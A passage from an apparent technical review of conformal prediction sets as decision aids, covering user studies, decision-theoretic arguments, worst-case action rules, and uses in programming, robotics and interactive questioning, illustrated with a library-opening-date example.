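| Objects | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 91.1% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

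All six improvements were statistically significant. On the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three labels. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

These results are weaker support for sets than they seem to be, because no group saw the model's top label alone. On emotions and names, that label was right more often than the people who had sets. On objects, people were more accurate than the model even without help, although they saw each photograph for only 0.22 seconds.

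The sets also helped most when they had only one member, which gives a single answer and implies confidence in it. In a follow-up on the emotion task, Cresswell and colleagues raised the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77 at the same target coverage, and people's accuracy fell to 56.9%. They were about as accurate as before on sets of any given size, but fewer sets had only one member.

Participants trusted the stated coverage. The screen for the emotion task showed "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by the set, and people chose a label from the set 92% of the time. On the other two tasks, the rate was also within about a percentage point of the stated figure. This trust is reasonable when coverage is similar across types of question, but it would mislead people on a type with much lower coverage. People with sets tended to do worse than people without help on objects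 that the model often got wrong, such as bandages and batteries.

Zhang and Kamali (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, included a group who saw only the top label. On easy images, people with conformal sets were no more accurate than people with a single label or a list of fixed length, and were sometimes less accurate. Sets had some advantage on images unlike those the model was trained on, especially when the sets were small. An earlier experiment by Babbar, Bhatt and Weller also compared sets with single labels, but Cresswell and colleagues point out that the experimenters chose the images by hand, partly to highlight cases where the top label was wrong.

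### Making people choose from the set

Some designers let people choose only from the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared this strict version with a lenient one that added an "Other" option. The study's 2,751 participants made 194,407 choices about images from 16 categories. People were right 76.0% of the time on their own, and the model's top label was right 84.8%. People did better with the strict version than with the lenient one at every risk level worth considering.

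With a strict system, a person can be right only if the set contains the right answer, so

$$P(\text{person right}) = P(\text{set contains the answer}) \times P(\text{person picks it} \mid \text{set contains it})$$

Smaller sets make the right answer easier to pick when it is included, but they include it less often. Suppose that when a set contains the right answer, people pick it 80% of the time at 98% coverage, 92% at 90% coverage, and 96% at 80% coverage. They are then right about 78%, 83% and 77% of the time overall. Since the highest coverage may not give the best decisions, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez search for the coverage level at which people are most accurate. To speed up the search, they assume that someone who picks the right answer from a set would also pick it from any smaller set that still contains it. One choice then provides evidence about many coverage levels.

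*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) suggests that requiring people to choose from the set helps because they don't have to learn when to trust it. But when the set omits the correct answer, this requirement forces an error on anyone who would have been right alone.

Restricting people's choices can also help them make a series of decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game about containing wildfires. For some players, an AI agent narrowed the actions available at each step. These players did about 30% better than players without help and over 2% better than the agent, which did much better than unaided players. The gain over the agent is the stronger evidence, because it shows that narrowing people's choices worked better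 than letting the agent play alone.

The same restriction would be hard to justify for open questions. If the form allowed only 1901 and 1904, a researcher who found in the minute book that the library opened in 1903 could not enter that year. Such cases would be common for some models, because the correct answer is often missing from the answers they sample.

People can also help build the set. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), sets that a person and a model built together outperformed those that either built alone. This result concerns the quality of the sets and doesn't show how people then use them.

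None of these experiments gave people a set of free-form answers from a language model. Someone labelling a photograph can look at it to choose among the labels, but someone who asks when a library opened usually doesn't know the answer. The experiments may therefore overstate how much sets would help users who have no other source, and they provide little evidence about users who can check an archive that records the answer.

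*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) notes that earlier work is also limited to settings where the person receives one set and then makes the final judgement. Chatbot users can ask more questions before they decide.

### What a person can do with coverage

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have not explained how people should use a set, even in theory. If a user knows the probability of each answer, decision theory says to take the action with the best average result. A set doesn't show which of its members are more credible, so a user following this rule has no single best way to act on it.

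People could use a set in several ways, and some of these go wrong:

- **Checking a guess.** The user decides on an answer first and then looks for it in the set. Some participants in image-labelling research described doing this.
- **Narrowing the search.** The user considers only the members. This saves effort when there are a thousand possible labels or a long list of medical tests.
- **Ruling conditions in or out.** Clinicians in interviews said they might use a set to exclude a condition that would make a treatment dangerous, or to spot patients who should stay in hospital.
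- **Spreading belief evenly.** The user treats the members as equally likely and everything else as impossible. For the Harrowmere question, this leads to the random choice that is right only 37.5% of the time.

A more sophisticated user could combine the set with what they already believe. Suppose a local historian starts out 60% sure of 1904 and gives 1901 a 20% chance. The system returns {1901, 1904} with 90% coverage. The historian then gives the two years a combined 90%, keeps the three-to-one ratio between them, and ends up 67.5% sure of 1904. Hullman and colleagues include this rule because people might follow it, but it relies on a mistaken idea of how the system produces sets, and it treats 90% as the probability that this particular set contains the right year.

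Sets make the most sense for people who know something, but not everything, about how the evidence relates to the answer. Someone who knew exactly how they relate would learn nothing from a set, and someone who knew nothing about it would have no obvious reason to be in charge of the decision. Designers rarely say what they assume the people in between know.

A system could easily address part of this critique by printing "1901 (9 of 20 samples) or 1904 (6 of 20)", which would at least stop users from choosing at random. Cresswell and colleagues deliberately withheld the model's ranking and scores, so their trial doesn't test this. But sample shares often overstate how likely an answer is to be correct, and Hullman and colleagues note that even a calibrated probability can mislead someone who has information the model lacks, like the user with the photograph.

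### Guarding against the worst case

The best theoretical defence of sets applies to users who care more about avoiding bad results than about doing well on average. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, consider someone who wants an assurance of the form "with probability at least 1 − α, the result will be worth at least this much", and wants the assured amount to be as high as possible. If this person knows only the set *C* and its coverage, and α is below one half, the best rule is to choose the action whose worst result within the set is least bad:

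$$a(C) = \arg\max_a \; \min_{y \in C} \; u(a, y)$$

Here *u*(*a*, *y*) is the value of action *a* when the right answer is *y*. "Best" means that no other rule gives a better assurance in the worst case consistent with the coverage. The assurance follows from coverage because, whenever the set contains the right answer, the user has already allowed for the result, so it can't be worse than the minimum.

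For example, suppose a researcher can't visit Harrowmere and has to order scans from the archive. A scan of only the right year is worth 10 points. A scan of 1900–1905 takes longer to read, so it is worth 5 if it includes the right year. A scan of every year is always worth 3, and a scan that misses the right year is worth nothing.

| Order | Average value | Worst within {1901, 1904} | Worst within {1899, 1901, 1904} |
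|---|---|---|---|
| 1901 only | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1904 only | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1900–1905 | 3.75 | 5 | 0 |
| Every year | 3.0 | 3 | 3 |

The cautious researcher orders 1900–1905 when given the two-year set, but all the years when given the three-year set, which comes from a stricter risk level. The set therefore affects what the researcher orders, even without probabilities attached.

Someone who wants the best average result should order 1901 alone and doesn't need the set. Kiyani and colleagues agree that such a person should be given calibrated probabilities and can then act as if they were true. For these users, a designer would do better to use the calibration data to correct the model's shares than to choose a threshold for sets.

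Kiyani and colleagues prove that even a cautious user who knew every probability could do no better than apply this rule to a well-designed set. But the right set depends on the user's values, and a designer can't always get it by applying a single threshold to a nonconformity score. In tests on medical diagnosis and recommendation systems, sets built with those values in mind gave better results than earlier methods at the same risk level. Building such sets is hard for a general-purpose chatbot for the same reason abstention is, because it rarely has information about what is at stake for the user.

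"Worst case" also means only the worst case inside the set. If the library opened in 1911, the scan of 1900–1905 is worthless. The chance of missing the right year on this question is 25%, even if coverage over all questions is 90%. The rule doesn't account for how much harm results when the set omits the right answer. That hardly matters for a library, but a doctor would want to know whether the omitted answers include a fatal one.

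### When a program can choose

Sets are easiest to defend when a machine can check the candidates with little effort. In the programming tests used by Shahrokhi and colleagues, a set succeeds if at least one of its programs passes every test case. A developer who has those tests can run all the candidates and keep one that passes, without reading the others. The cost *c* is then close to zero, so even a candidate with a small chance of being right is worth adding.

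If no program in the set passes the tests, the developer knows that the set has failed. A reader given {1901, 1904} gets no such warning if both answers are wrong. However, a program can pass every test and still fail on a case that nobody thought to test.

A system that has tests could simply keep sampling until a program passed, so the guarantee is mainly useful for planning. Because Shahrokhi and colleagues' method fixes the number of samples in advance, the system can produce them all in one batch.

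Noorani and colleagues add the label "Everything Else" to a set when the right answer may not be among the samples. A set with this label rules nothing out for a person, but a program could treat the label as a signal to run a search.

### When the system can ask

A system can also use the size of a set to decide whether to ask for help. A household robot told to "bring me the cup", when there is a red cup and a blue one on the table, could act if its set of plausible actions had one member and ask if it had two. Ren and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2023, in *Robots That Ask For Help*. Asking interrupts the person, but the reply tells the robot which cup they want, which it could not have worked out itself. A set whose only member is wrong is more dangerous here than in a chatbot, because the robot would act on it without asking.

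Chan, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, use sets to decide which question to ask next. At each turn, their system estimates how large the set would be, on average, after the reply to each possible question, and asks the question with the smallest estimate.

The first test used the game Twenty Questions. One copy of a small Llama model answered questions about an animal from a list of twenty, and another copy tried to guess it. When replies could be full sentences, the system guessed correctly 83% of the time, after an average of 10.6 questions. Choosing questions by the entropy of the model's own probabilities gave 65%, after an average of 10.0 questions. When replies could only be yes or no, most of this advantage disappeared. The system scored 37% and the entropy method 31%, while a method that plans several questions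 ahead scored 57%.

The second test used multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. One model played a doctor who started with little information, and another played the patient. Choosing the doctor's questions by set size gave better diagnoses than choosing them by entropy in internal medicine and paediatrics. The two methods did about equally well in neurology, which had only 36 calibration cases and where coverage fell below its target. Chan and colleagues built the doctor's questions from facts already in each patient's record, so every question had an answer. Real patients often don't know the answer, or describe a symptom in a misleading way.

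This method uses sets to guide the conversation but does not guarantee its result. It aims for coverage averaged over randomly generated conversations of a given length. Real conversations are not random, because the system chooses each question for its effect on the set. Chan and colleagues leave control of the final error rate to future work.

Asking the user works only when the user has the missing information, such as which of the library's two openings they mean. Comparing answers to reworded questions, as Azizi does, is one way to tell whether the user has it.

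### Evidence from professional use

In *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, Ashby, Nguyen and Luo review 106 studies, published from 2023 to early 2026, of conformal methods for language models. They write that organizations have successfully deployed conformal prediction in several high-stakes settings, but they mean the technique in general, not assistants that return sets of answers.

In one comparison, methods that use only a model's sampled text tended to produce smaller sets, with coverage closer to the target, than methods that use its internal probabilities. But set size and coverage don't measure whether a doctor or lawyer makes better decisions when given these sets.

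A more direct test would give professionals the same questions with help from a model that gives a single answer and its confidence, one that can abstain, or one that returns a set of answers. Participants would keep their usual reference works, since a set is of little use to someone who can't check it, and the researchers would record how long they took. Accuracy alone would be a poor measure of their decisions. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor who follows up a possible melanoma even though psoriasis is more likely. The choice is sensible even if the patient turns out to have psoriasis, because missing a melanoma would be far worse than an unnecessary follow-up.
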